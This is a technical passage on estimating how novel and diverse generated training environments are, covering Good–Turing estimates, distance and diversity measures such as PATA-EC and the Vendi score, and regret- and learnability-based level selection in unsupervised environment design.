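The practical estimate requires no access to the code. The developer draws n levels independently, sorts them into categories and counts the categories that contain exactly one level, called *singletons*. The Good–Turing rule, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next level falls in an unseen category:

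chance of a new category ≈ number of singletons / n

If 40 categories appear once among 10,000 levels, the estimate is 0.4%, or one new category in about 250 further levels.

This is because each level in a sample of n + 1 independent levels is equally likely to have come last. The last level is new only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other level shares its category. The chance that level n + 1 is new therefore equals the expected share of singletons among n + 1 levels. *Forking* (2026) gives the same identity in algebra. The practical rule uses the share of singletons among the n levels already drawn, which makes little difference in a large sample.

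A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new categories will appear in the next tn levels:

new categories ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

Here f₁ is the number of categories seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. With f₁ = 40, f₂ = 25 and f₃ = 18, another 1,000 levels (t = 0.1) should add about 3.8 new categories. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), the formula works well until the sample has doubled and can become unstable after that. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to extrapolate further when estimating how much knowledge a language model has not yet expressed.

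These estimates are unstable when the sample is small. In an example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the true share, which the example assumes to be 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that occurs only once would have changed the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

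The rule can also be inaccurate for large samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n, which for 10,000 levels means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points. The error is usually much smaller when there are few singletons, but even an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the generator has nothing new left to produce. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution.

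### The width of the categories

The answer depends heavily on how finely the developer divides the levels. Suppose a generator spreads its levels evenly over a chart of two measurements, and the developer draws 10,000 of them. The expected results for four grids are:

| Grid | Categories | Categories seen | Seen exactly once | Chance the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | practically 0% |
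| 50 × 50 | 2,500 | 2,454 | 183 | 1.8% |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 6,321 | 3,679 | 36.8% |
| 500 × 500 | 250,000 | 9,803 | 9,608 | 96.1% |

These figures come from a formula in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), which gives the expected number of types still unseen after n draws from K equally likely ones as K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. The same generator has produced nearly all the possible types on the first grid but very few of those on the last.

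A developer should therefore fix the categories before drawing the sample, and report results for more than one category width. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) varies the width in its study of how much of the range of human answers language models cover. It counts a human answer as covered if a model's answer lies within some distance of it, and repeats the count for several distances. The models fell short of the human baseline at every distance tested, so that conclusion does not depend on one choice of distance. For training, the most useful categories would separate levels that require different skills, such as crossing lava with a potion and crossing it with a wand.

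### Generators that respond to results

Software testers have used these estimates on a large scale with *fuzzers*, programs that generate inputs to find faults in other software. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated each path through the tested program as a category and ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, there were 447 singletons, which gave a 7 in 1 million chance that the next input would find a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 singletons, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in 1 million.

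Böhme also estimated the total number of paths, using a formula that adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, but this estimate was less stable. The figures imply a total of roughly 6,370 paths at 12 hours, which was too high. At 24 hours they imply roughly 5,200, which was too low, because AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week.

One likely cause is that AFL does not draw its inputs independently. It adapts to what earlier inputs reached, so some paths become easier to find as the run goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the chance of a discovery when a fuzzer adapts in this way. A tester who trusted them might stop a run that needed to be orders of magnitude longer.

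Other researchers have proposed waiting before estimating until the number of categories seen exactly once is no greater than the number seen exactly twice. By then, feedback should have little effect. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule, partly on artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance. The proof supporting the rule applies only when all categories are equally likely.

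A teacher that picks levels according to the agent's progress breaks the independence assumption in the same way. A developer can avoid this by freezing the teacher, its archive and the agent at a checkpoint, drawing several thousand levels independently from the frozen system, and applying the Good–Turing rule to those. The estimate holds only for that checkpoint, and a later one may give a higher figure if the agent's progress has led to new kinds of level. The estimate also counts every new category equally, so a maze that barely falls into a new bin adds as much as one with a structure that no earlier level had.

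## Measuring how different two environments are

A *distance* measures how much two environments differ, whereas sorting them into categories shows only whether they fall in the same one. It is zero for identical environments and grows as they become less alike. A developer can compute a distance from the environments' parameters, their tiles, the text of their code, or the scores that a group of agents gets in them. The computation required increases roughly in that order, and each of these distances is misleading for some pairs of environments.

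### Parameters

The cheapest distance compares the settings θ and φ that produced the two environments:

d(θ, φ) = √Σ(θᵢ − φᵢ)²

When each environment is defined by a list of parameter settings, computing the distance between two environments takes one subtraction per parameter. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), which describes a system that evolves obstacle courses, measured novelty by the distances between these lists. It called this a "genetic" measure because the settings describe how to build a course, not what a walker does in it.

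The measured distance between two environments depends on the units of their parameters. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counts a course as challenging if its stumps reach a height of 2.4 or its gaps a width of 6.0. Either change is enough to make a course challenging, but raising the stumps from 0 to 2.4 moves it a distance of 2.4, while widening the gaps from 0 to 6.0 moves it 6.0. Dividing each parameter by its usual range reduces this problem.

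One parameter setting can also produce many environments, as Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) point out in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*. For example, POET's parameters give a range of stump heights, so two courses at distance zero can have different stumps.

In the 13 by 13 maze, the parameters fix every cell, but the distance between them is still a poor measure of how different two mazes are. If walls count as 1 and open cells as 0, the squared distance between two wall layouts is the number of cells in which they differ. Suppose a wall crosses the grid with one gap at its left end, and the start and goal lie on either side of its right end. The route takes 26 steps. Moving the gap to the right end changes only two cells but cuts the route to two steps. By contrast, two random layouts of scattered blocks differ in about 70 cells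 on average, out of a possible 100, and roughly 95% of pairs differ in 60 to 80. Nearly all such pairs therefore count as very different, even though the layouts are much alike.

### Tiles and compression

*Compression distance* works on the finished level, written out as a string of characters. If two levels have much in common, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs. Suppose the two levels compress to a and b bytes, with a no larger than b, and the two strings joined end to end compress to c bytes. The formula is:

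compression distance = (c − a) / b

If two levels compress to 100 bytes each, their normalized compression distance is 0.1 when the pair compresses to 110 bytes and 0.9 when it compresses to 190. Each comparison requires compressing one joined string, which is quick, but comparing every pair among 10,000 levels takes about 50 million of these compressions.

In *Towards Objective Metrics for Procedurally Generated Video Game Levels*, Beukman, James and Cleghorn (2022) tested this distance on mazes and *Super Mario Bros.* levels. The results depended heavily on how they turned a level into a string. As levels got larger, the distances between them also rose and converged, until nearly all pairs looked equally different. A likely reason is that random details, which do not compress, make up most of a large level.

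One test used generated mazes of 30 by 30 tiles that all had the same path from start to goal. The other tiles were random, but the player could not reach them. Most pairs were very different by compression distance, but all the mazes were identical when compared by the moves a planning program made in them.

Another option is to compare how often small patterns occur. A program can count every 2 by 2 block of tiles in each level, turn the counts into frequencies P and Q, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

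D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all patterns x, and a small constant added to every count prevents division by zero. The divergence is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q can change it. Computing it takes one pass through each level. Two layouts of scattered blocks have similar pattern frequencies, so the divergence between them is small, while a corridor maze diverges widely from both. This fits the designers' complaint about oatmeal better than counting cells does. But moving the gap in the dividing wall changes only a few blocks, so this measure also misses the difference between 26 steps and two.

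### Embeddings of text and code

Many newer environments are programs or written tasks, with no grid of tiles to compare. An *embedding model* is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two such vectors u and v depends on the angle between them:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

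The developer runs the model once per environment, after which each comparison takes a few hundred multiplications.

Two programs can have the same maze and rewards, even if one is about a van delivering parcels and the other is about a knight in a dungeon. Their embeddings may be far apart, although the same policy solves both. Changing a minus sign in one of the programs so that touching lava earns a reward leaves the text almost the same, but the best policy may be the opposite.

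*R-Diverse* (2026) describes the first kind of error in systems where a language model writes its own training questions. Measures of surface overlap fail to detect when differently worded questions require the same reasoning skill, which the paper calls a "surface diversity illusion". Embeddings should handle rewording better than counts of shared words, but they may not distinguish questions that require different skills.

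The choice of model matters too. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found that a model built to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic. They recommend checking that a model responds to the kind of difference being measured. For training environments, a developer could collect pairs known to need the same skill and pairs known to need different skills, then see whether the distances are larger for the second group.

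### How environments rank agents

Wang and colleagues needed a distance measure that did not depend on parameters. Their enhanced version of POET describes terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground. These networks gain nodes and connections during a run, so two networks may have no matching parameters to subtract.

Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization (*PATA-EC*) compares environments by ranking the same population of agents in each. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may rank last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps, because it can step over them. A change in the order suggests that the new environment rewards a different ability. The measure has four steps.

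1. Evaluate every current and archived agent in the environment.
2. Clip the scores to a lower and an upper bound, so that differences between agents that fail outright, or between agents that have mastered the environment, do not count.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the rank vectors of two environments.

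In the invented example below, five agents attempt three mazes and score up to 100. The bounds are 10 and 90, and tied agents share the average of their ranks. Mazes 1 and 2 have scattered blocks in different places, while Maze 3 is a labyrinth.

| Agent | Maze 1: score → clipped → rank | Maze 2: score → clipped → rank | Maze 3: score → clipped → rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 → 90 → 0.375 | 91 → 90 → 0.375 | 12 → 12 → −0.25 |
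| B | 94 → 90 → 0.375 | 96 → 90 → 0.375 | 4 → 10 → −0.5 |
| C | 70 → 70 → 0 | 62 → 62 → 0 | 30 → 30 → 0 |
| D | 45 → 45 → −0.25 | 38 → 38 → −0.25 | 75 → 75 → 0.5 |
| E | 5 → 10 → −0.5 | 8 → 10 → −0.5 | 55 → 55 → 0.25 |

The distance between Mazes 1 and 2 is zero, however many walls differ. Without clipping it would be 0.35, because A and B swap places at the top. The distance between Mazes 1 and 3 is:

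√(0.625² + 0.875² + 0² + 0.75² + 0.75²) ≈ 1.51

This is close to 1.58, the distance between two exactly opposite orders of five agents.

Most of the computation PATA-EC needs goes to evaluating agents. In POET each environment has its own agent, so 100 environments require 10,000 scores, one for each agent in each environment. POET already produces some of these when it tests whether an agent from one environment does better in another. Wang and colleagues compared PATA-EC with the original distance, which POET's developers had designed by hand for obstacle courses. The system reached the same variety and difficulty with both, but PATA-EC took 82.4% more optimization steps. This is a moderate increase for a measure that also works where no hand-designed distance exists.

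PATA-EC can treat an impossible environment and a trivial one as identical. In a maze with its goal walled in, every agent scores below the lower bound, and in an empty room every agent may score above the upper bound. If so, clipping the scores to these bounds leaves all five agents tied in both environments, and the distance between the two is zero. POET avoids this by first discarding environments that are too hard or too easy, and anyone else who uses the measure needs a similar filter.

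Two solvable environments can also require different skills and still rank the agents in the same order. If the same agents can cross lava with a potion and with a wand, PATA-EC cannot distinguish the two levels. Chance can also make similar environments look different. Agents that average 50 and 51 may swap ranks when the test is repeated, and this swap counts as much as one between agents that average 20 and 80. Running each agent several times makes this less likely but multiplies the computation required.

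Teoh and colleagues add that the method requires a population of trained agents, so it does not suit training that produces only one agent. They also object that the order of the scores does not show whether an environment puts an agent in situations it has rarely encountered.

### Scoring one environment

A new environment has a distance to every earlier one, and a developer usually wants a single number. The common choice is the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

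novelty(E) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ is the distance from E to the most similar earlier environment, d₂ to the next most similar, and so on. Wang and colleagues used k = 5. If the five nearest environments lie at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the novelty is 0.5. Because only the nearest neighbours count, very different environments do not affect the score, however many there are.

With k = 1, the score is the distance to the closest match, so an exact copy always scores zero. A copy can score well when k is larger, because the score is then an average distance. For example, with k = 5, if one earlier environment is identical and the next four lie at a distance of 1.25, the novelty is 1.0. A developer who uses a larger k should therefore remove duplicates first.

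The score also depends on which environments the developer keeps for comparison. POET compares each candidate with both current and retired environments so that it does not keep generating environments similar to earlier ones. *R-Diverse* notes that a system that enforces diversity only within the current batch may cycle through the same few kinds of task from one batch to the next.

### Scoring a whole set

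The usual diversity score for a set of environments is the mean distance over all pairs, but repetition can raise it. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a unit square. The mean distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points coincide at each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread across the square. A generator that maximized this score might produce four extreme levels and copy them.

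Averaging each item's distance to its nearest neighbour penalizes copies, but it can give a less varied set a higher score. Fifteen copies of one maze plus a single different maze get a positive score, while eight different mazes that each appear twice get zero.

Adding copies of an environment does not change the number of occupied cells in a chart. However, this number depends on the width of the cells, and it is the same whether two occupied cells are neighbours or at opposite ends of the chart.

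The *Vendi score* avoids fixed cells. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. The user first chooses a similarity that is 1 for identical items and usually 0 for items with nothing in common. The similarities of all pairs among n items form an n by n table K. Dividing K by n gives a matrix with n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is:

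Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

(The logarithm is natural, and terms with λᵢ = 0 count as zero.) Take three environments, two of them identical and the third completely different:

K = 
| | X | X (copy) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X (copy) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this case, the eigenvalues of K/3 are the shares of the two distinct environments, 2/3 and 1/3, plus a zero for the copy. The score is exp(0.637) ≈ 1.89, so the set is about as diverse as 1.9 completely different environments. The score is below 2 because the shares are unequal. Three completely different environments would score 3, and three identical ones would score 1. If Y had a similarity of 0.5 to X instead of 0, the score would fall to about 1.67.

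A set of levels can have a low Vendi score and still include one that requires an important skill, because a single rare level adds little to the score. For example, a set of 99 identical scattered layouts and one labyrinth scores only 1.06, even if the labyrinth is the only level that requires backtracking.

Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³. When the similarity is a product of embeddings with d numbers each, an equivalent calculation takes time proportional to d²n. For 10,000 environments and 384 numbers, that is nearly 700 times less. With these embeddings, the score cannot exceed 384, however many environments the set contains. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) found that with some other similarities, such as the widely used Gaussian function of distance, the score did not settle at practical sample sizes. Developers should therefore compare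 sets of equal size.

The score can also fall when items become more different. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed three points on a circle, measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, and moved one point away from the other two. The score fell from 1.941 to 1.916 because the formula treats exactly opposite vectors as the same direction. Two environments with opposite embeddings therefore score 1, the same as two identical environments.

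Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three requirements for a diversity score on sets of a fixed size. The score should rise when the distance between any two items grows, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and never jump after a tiny change. None of the 14 existing measures they examined met all three. They constructed two that do, but both are impractical to compute for large sets. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) proves that its measure meets the requirements for points compared by ordinary Euclidean distance, which would include PATA-EC's rank vectors.

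A measure that fails a requirement in a constructed case can still be useful. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how far apart the categories were. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, a measure computed from a graph of the embeddings. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Changes in how far apart the categories were proved hardest to detect. This is a concern for training environments, where ten versions of a maze are presumably less useful than ten different games. The test used only simulated points and text, so the ranking of the measures may not hold for environments.

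*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the Vendi score to environments that a language model wrote as Python programs for its own training. When the model received documents from a large collection as inspiration, it produced the equivalent of 68 distinct environments per 100. Without the documents, it produced the equivalent of only 4, and late in the run it wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

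A set of environments can be diverse by its embeddings and still make an agent worse. One variant kept the documents, but the model did not learn to design better environments and had no memory of earlier ones. Its diversity score was 70 per 100, yet it averaged 40.5 on eight benchmarks, below the untrained model's 50.2. The run without documents reached 53.5. The comparison between these two runs is limited because they differed in more than one respect, and the 53.5 comes from the run's best checkpoint, near step 111, long before the repeated mazes at steps 290 to 312.

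### Far away but predictable

Novelty can also be defined by prediction instead of distance. A *prediction-based* measure scores a new example by how badly a model that has learned from earlier examples predicts it. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity* (Canaan, Menzel and colleagues, 2018) shows how the two kinds of measure can give opposite results. Suppose the earlier examples are the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and the new one is (10, 100). Its nearest neighbour is about 91 units away, so it is highly novel by distance. But a model that has learned the curve y = x² predicts it perfectly, so its novelty by prediction is zero.

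A point can also be close to another and still be poorly predicted. The point (1, 4) is only one unit from (2, 4), but the model predicts a height of 1 and is wrong by 3. Similarly, an agent that has learned how corridors work may make accurate predictions in a maze with a completely new layout. If one ordinary-looking tile in a familiar maze became slippery, the maze would be almost identical by distance, but the agent would wrongly predict what happens on that tile.

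Canaan and colleagues see no fundamental difference between the two kinds of novelty. A distance is in effect a very simple model that predicts new examples will lie near old ones, and a more complex model can also define a distance. The disagreement over (10, 100) therefore reflects how much the observer has learned, as with Cardona-Rivera's kaleidoscope.

A high score of either kind can still be worthless. Canaan and colleagues give the example of a poem generator that prints long strings of random characters. Each string is far from the earlier ones and impossible to predict, but a reader learns nothing from it.

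## Checking that a new environment can teach the agent something

A novel environment can be useless for training. A maze with its goal walled in can be far from every earlier maze under any distance measure, yet no agent can learn to solve it. If a hidden coin toss decides whether the door to the goal opens, practice cannot make the outcome more predictable. A developer who adds environments for their novelty therefore also has to check that the agent can learn from them. Researchers in unsupervised environment design (UED) first based this check on regret and later on the agent's success rate.

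### A game between teacher and agent

Unsupervised environment design (UED) treats training as a game between a teacher and an agent. The teacher chooses a level θ, and the agent, with policy π, tries to get a high return U(π, θ). The developer chooses the teacher's reward. One obvious choice is to reward the teacher when the agent's return is low, so that the teacher searches for the agent's weaknesses.

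Such a teacher scores best by walling in the goal, and the one Dennis and colleagues trained did build mazes with unreachable goals. The agents it trained succeeded in 10% of trials on the Labyrinth test and in none on Maze, well below PAIRED's results. In another experiment, the teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the teacher could push as hard as the robot, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

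Regret avoids this by comparing the agent with the best possible policy for the level, π*:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Regret is the highest achievable average reward minus the agent's average reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. An impossible maze has a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze the agent always solves has a regret of 1 − 1 = 0. Regret is positive only if the maze is solvable but the agent sometimes fails it. A regret-maximizing teacher therefore does not need the hand-set difficulty thresholds that POET uses.

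In this game, the agent aims for a *minimax regret* policy, one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds on every solvable level under two conditions. Some policy must be able to succeed on all of those levels, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of rewards within either group.

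For example, suppose the reward is between 0.8 and 1 for success, depending on speed, and 0 for failure. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2, while one that fails even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 on that level. Minimizing the worst-case regret rules out the second policy. If the reward for slow successes were only 0.1, rewards for success would differ by up to 0.9, while a slow success and a failure would differ by only 0.1, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

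The guarantee also requires the game to reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may never converge to such an equilibrium.

### PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each level, which is rarely available. PAIRED replaces that policy with a second learning agent, the antagonist. The agent the developer wants to train is the protagonist. Each round has four steps.

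1. The teacher, a neural network, places the start, the goal and then the walls one by one.
2. Both agents attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

If the goal is walled in, both agents fail and the teacher gets no reward. If agents get more reward for faster solutions, the teacher's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not, so the difficulty should rise gradually. However, the estimated regret is also zero for a solvable maze that neither agent can solve yet.

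Later methods mostly dropped the learned teacher. It has to place dozens of walls before it receives any reward, which makes it hard to learn which walls mattered. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, add that such teachers have difficulty keeping their levels diverse.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) summarizes *prioritized level replay* (PLR), which generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones.

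1. With some probability, draw new random levels, let the agent attempt them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Store the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer.
3. Otherwise, replay levels from the buffer and update their estimates. Levels with high estimates, and those not replayed for a long time, are more likely to come up.

Standard PLR trains the agent on both new and replayed levels, while robust PLR trains it only on replayed levels and uses new ones only to find candidates for replay.

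*ACCEL* adds a mutation step. After replaying a level, it makes a few random edits, such as moving a wall, and stores the result if its estimated regret is high. Over many rounds, simple levels can develop into complex ones. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that this relies on small edits changing regret only slightly. This assumption can fail, since moving one gap in a wall can turn a long route into a short one.

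### Two estimates of regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own forecasts. Alongside the policy, training produces a *value function* V, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current position. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares this forecast with the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, Rmax, and averages over the T steps of an attempt:

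MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (Rmax − V(oₜ))

Here oₜ is the observation at step t. *Positive value loss* (PVL) measures how often and how far the agent does better than its forecast. The surprise at one step is δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), the reward plus the new forecast minus the old one. PVL adds up the later surprises from each step, giving distant ones less weight, and counts only positive totals:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

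The inner sum runs from step t to the end of the attempt, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the weights shrink.

Both estimates depend on the quality of the forecasts. The invented example below compares three solvable mazes. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For simplicity, γ and λ are 1 and the forecast stays constant during an attempt.

| | Agent succeeds half the time | Agent always succeeds | Agent has never succeeded |
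|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| MaxMC, accurate forecasts | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| PVL, accurate forecasts | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC, forecast always 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| PVL, forecast always 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the agent's forecasts are accurate, both estimates give a high score to the maze it solves half the time, but not to the one it has never solved. If the agent cannot tell the mazes apart and always forecasts 0.6, MaxMC gives the mastered maze the same score as the one solved half the time, and PVL ranks the mastered maze first.

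### 2,500 levels for a simulated robot

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such errors occur in practice. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot with continuous steering must reach a goal without hitting anything. The robot senses its surroundings only through laser distance readings, so it has to forecast its return from limited information.

They took the best agent trained by PLR with MaxMC and ran it on random levels. They selected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate, from levels the agent almost never solved to levels it almost always solved. They then ran the agent on the selected levels again and compared each level's MaxMC and PVL scores with the agent's success rate p on that level and with p(1−p), their measure of learnability.

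MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that many levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor forecasts are the root cause, which fits the example above.

The levels stored during training supported the same conclusion. On average, agents already succeeded in 84% to 85% of attempts on the levels in PLR's buffer and 94% to 97% on those in ACCEL's. Mean learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25. The agents therefore practiced mostly on levels they could already solve.

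To find out whether regret itself was at fault, the team built an oracle that drew only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This oracle was the only method that matched their own on both the hand-designed tests and each agent's worst levels. The same score did poorly when the draw included unsolvable levels, because they have p = 0 and so get the top score of 1. Regret was therefore a useful score in this simulator, although the usual estimates of it were poor.

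### Sampling by success rate

The method that Rutherford and colleagues proposed, *sampling for learnability*, measures success directly. With the default settings, it works as follows.

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Compute the success rate p and the score p(1−p) for each level.
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest scores.
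4. Train for 50 updates, taking half of each batch from the kept levels and half from new random ones. Then start again.

| Success rate p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1−p) | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.09 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0 |

One reason to use p(1 − p) is that p is the chance that the agent succeeds and has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much room it has left to improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest where the agent is least consistent. Rutherford and colleagues cite a derivation that, in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step.

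Excluding levels that the agent always fails or always solves accounts for only part of the benefit of p(1−p). Rutherford and colleagues gave every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 the same score. This did worse than p(1−p), though it still beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav, and PLR in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with many different rules and goals. Moving the peak score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 worked badly.

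The kept levels had a mean learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for all the random levels drawn. They differed from the levels in PLR's buffer mainly in requiring tight turns and careful steering around obstacles. Their shortest routes were only marginally longer, and they had marginally fewer walls. A chart of route length against wall count would therefore have shown two similar sets of levels, even though the kept levels trained much better agents.

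Sampling for learnability gave the best results on each agent's worst levels in every environment where Rutherford and colleagues ran this test, although the oracle matched it in JaxNav. Its advantage was smaller on other tests. Most methods did about equally well on hand-designed Minigrid mazes and had similar average success on random solvable levels in single-robot JaxNav. PLR and ACCEL also improved when the team replaced their MaxMC score with p(1−p), which supports the view that the score was the main problem.

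The extra attempts took little time in these tests because thousands ran in parallel on a graphics processor. In Minigrid, they took 2.2 seconds of a 37.9-second training cycle. In a slow simulator, they could take longer than the training itself.

Too few attempts can make a useful level look impossible. An agent with a 5% success rate on a level has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. The level would then score zero, even though it might teach the agent the next skill it needs.

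Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to deterministic tasks with pass-or-fail results. Determinism matters because the agent's success rate in the maze with the coin-toss door stays at 0.5, so that maze keeps the highest possible score forever. The method also relies on random generation to produce some suitable levels, which is unlikely when valid levels are very rare. Other papers have still adopted the score, including *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

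### How true regret can stall training

The JaxNav oracle worked well, but exact regret can keep an agent on levels where it has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

The paper's main example has two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. The agent's best strategy is to guess, which gives an average reward of 0. The best policy for either maze alone would get 1, so the agent's regret is 1 and training cannot reduce it.

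Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, even for an agent that always fails. Regret in the T-mazes stays higher, so a teacher that maximizes regret will keep choosing them. The agent already has a minimax regret policy, so the guarantee holds, but the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

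Beukman and colleagues ran this experiment with robust PLR and exact regret. The agent trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another experiment, the agent had to pull the one correct lever out of 64. The teacher could show or hide the answer, and rewards and penalties were ten times as large when it was hidden. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent then failed even when the answer was visible.

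Their proposed repair, an algorithm called *ReMiDi*, plays the regret game in rounds.

1. Train the agent and teacher on the usual regret game.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation it could meet on the levels the teacher chose.
3. Remove those levels, and any others the agent could not tell apart from them, and play the game again on the rest. Change the agent's behaviour only in situations that could not have arisen before.
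4. Repeat until no levels remain or the computing budget runs out.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original guarantee, and its worst-case regret on the remaining levels does not increase. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent guessed when the answer was hidden and always chose correctly when it was visible.

ReMiDi requires checking whether a given sequence of observations and actions could have occurred on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could compute this exactly in their small test environments, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere. They also designed those environments to cause stagnation, and say it has seldom been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that inaccurate regret estimates lead to less consistent selection of the same levels, so stagnation could become more common as estimates improve.

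Sampling by p(1−p) has the same problem. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so both mazes score 0.25. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that levels like these may exist for any scoring function.

### Better estimates, and mazes built during the attempt

Mead and colleagues tried to make regret estimates more sensitive to hard levels. PVL is high when the agent does better than it predicted, but on hard levels the agent usually does worse. MaxMC depends on the agent getting at least one good result, which is also unlikely on hard levels. Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), identifies good positions that the agent reached and then wasted.

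For each step, MNA finds the highest total of reward and forecast that the agent reached over the next few steps, then subtracts the total at the end of those steps. Suppose an agent in a maze picks up a key and its forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.8, then drops to 0 when time runs out. The gap of 0.8 suggests that a better policy could have finished the maze. MNA averages these gaps over different numbers of steps and over the whole attempt.

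An overoptimistic forecast could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This brings back part of the original difficulty, because a solvable level also scores zero until the agent first solves it.

They also returned to the learned teacher and made its task easier. In *dynamic environment generation* (DEGen), the teacher builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. It receives a reward for each part during the attempt, and it doesn't build corners the agent never visits.

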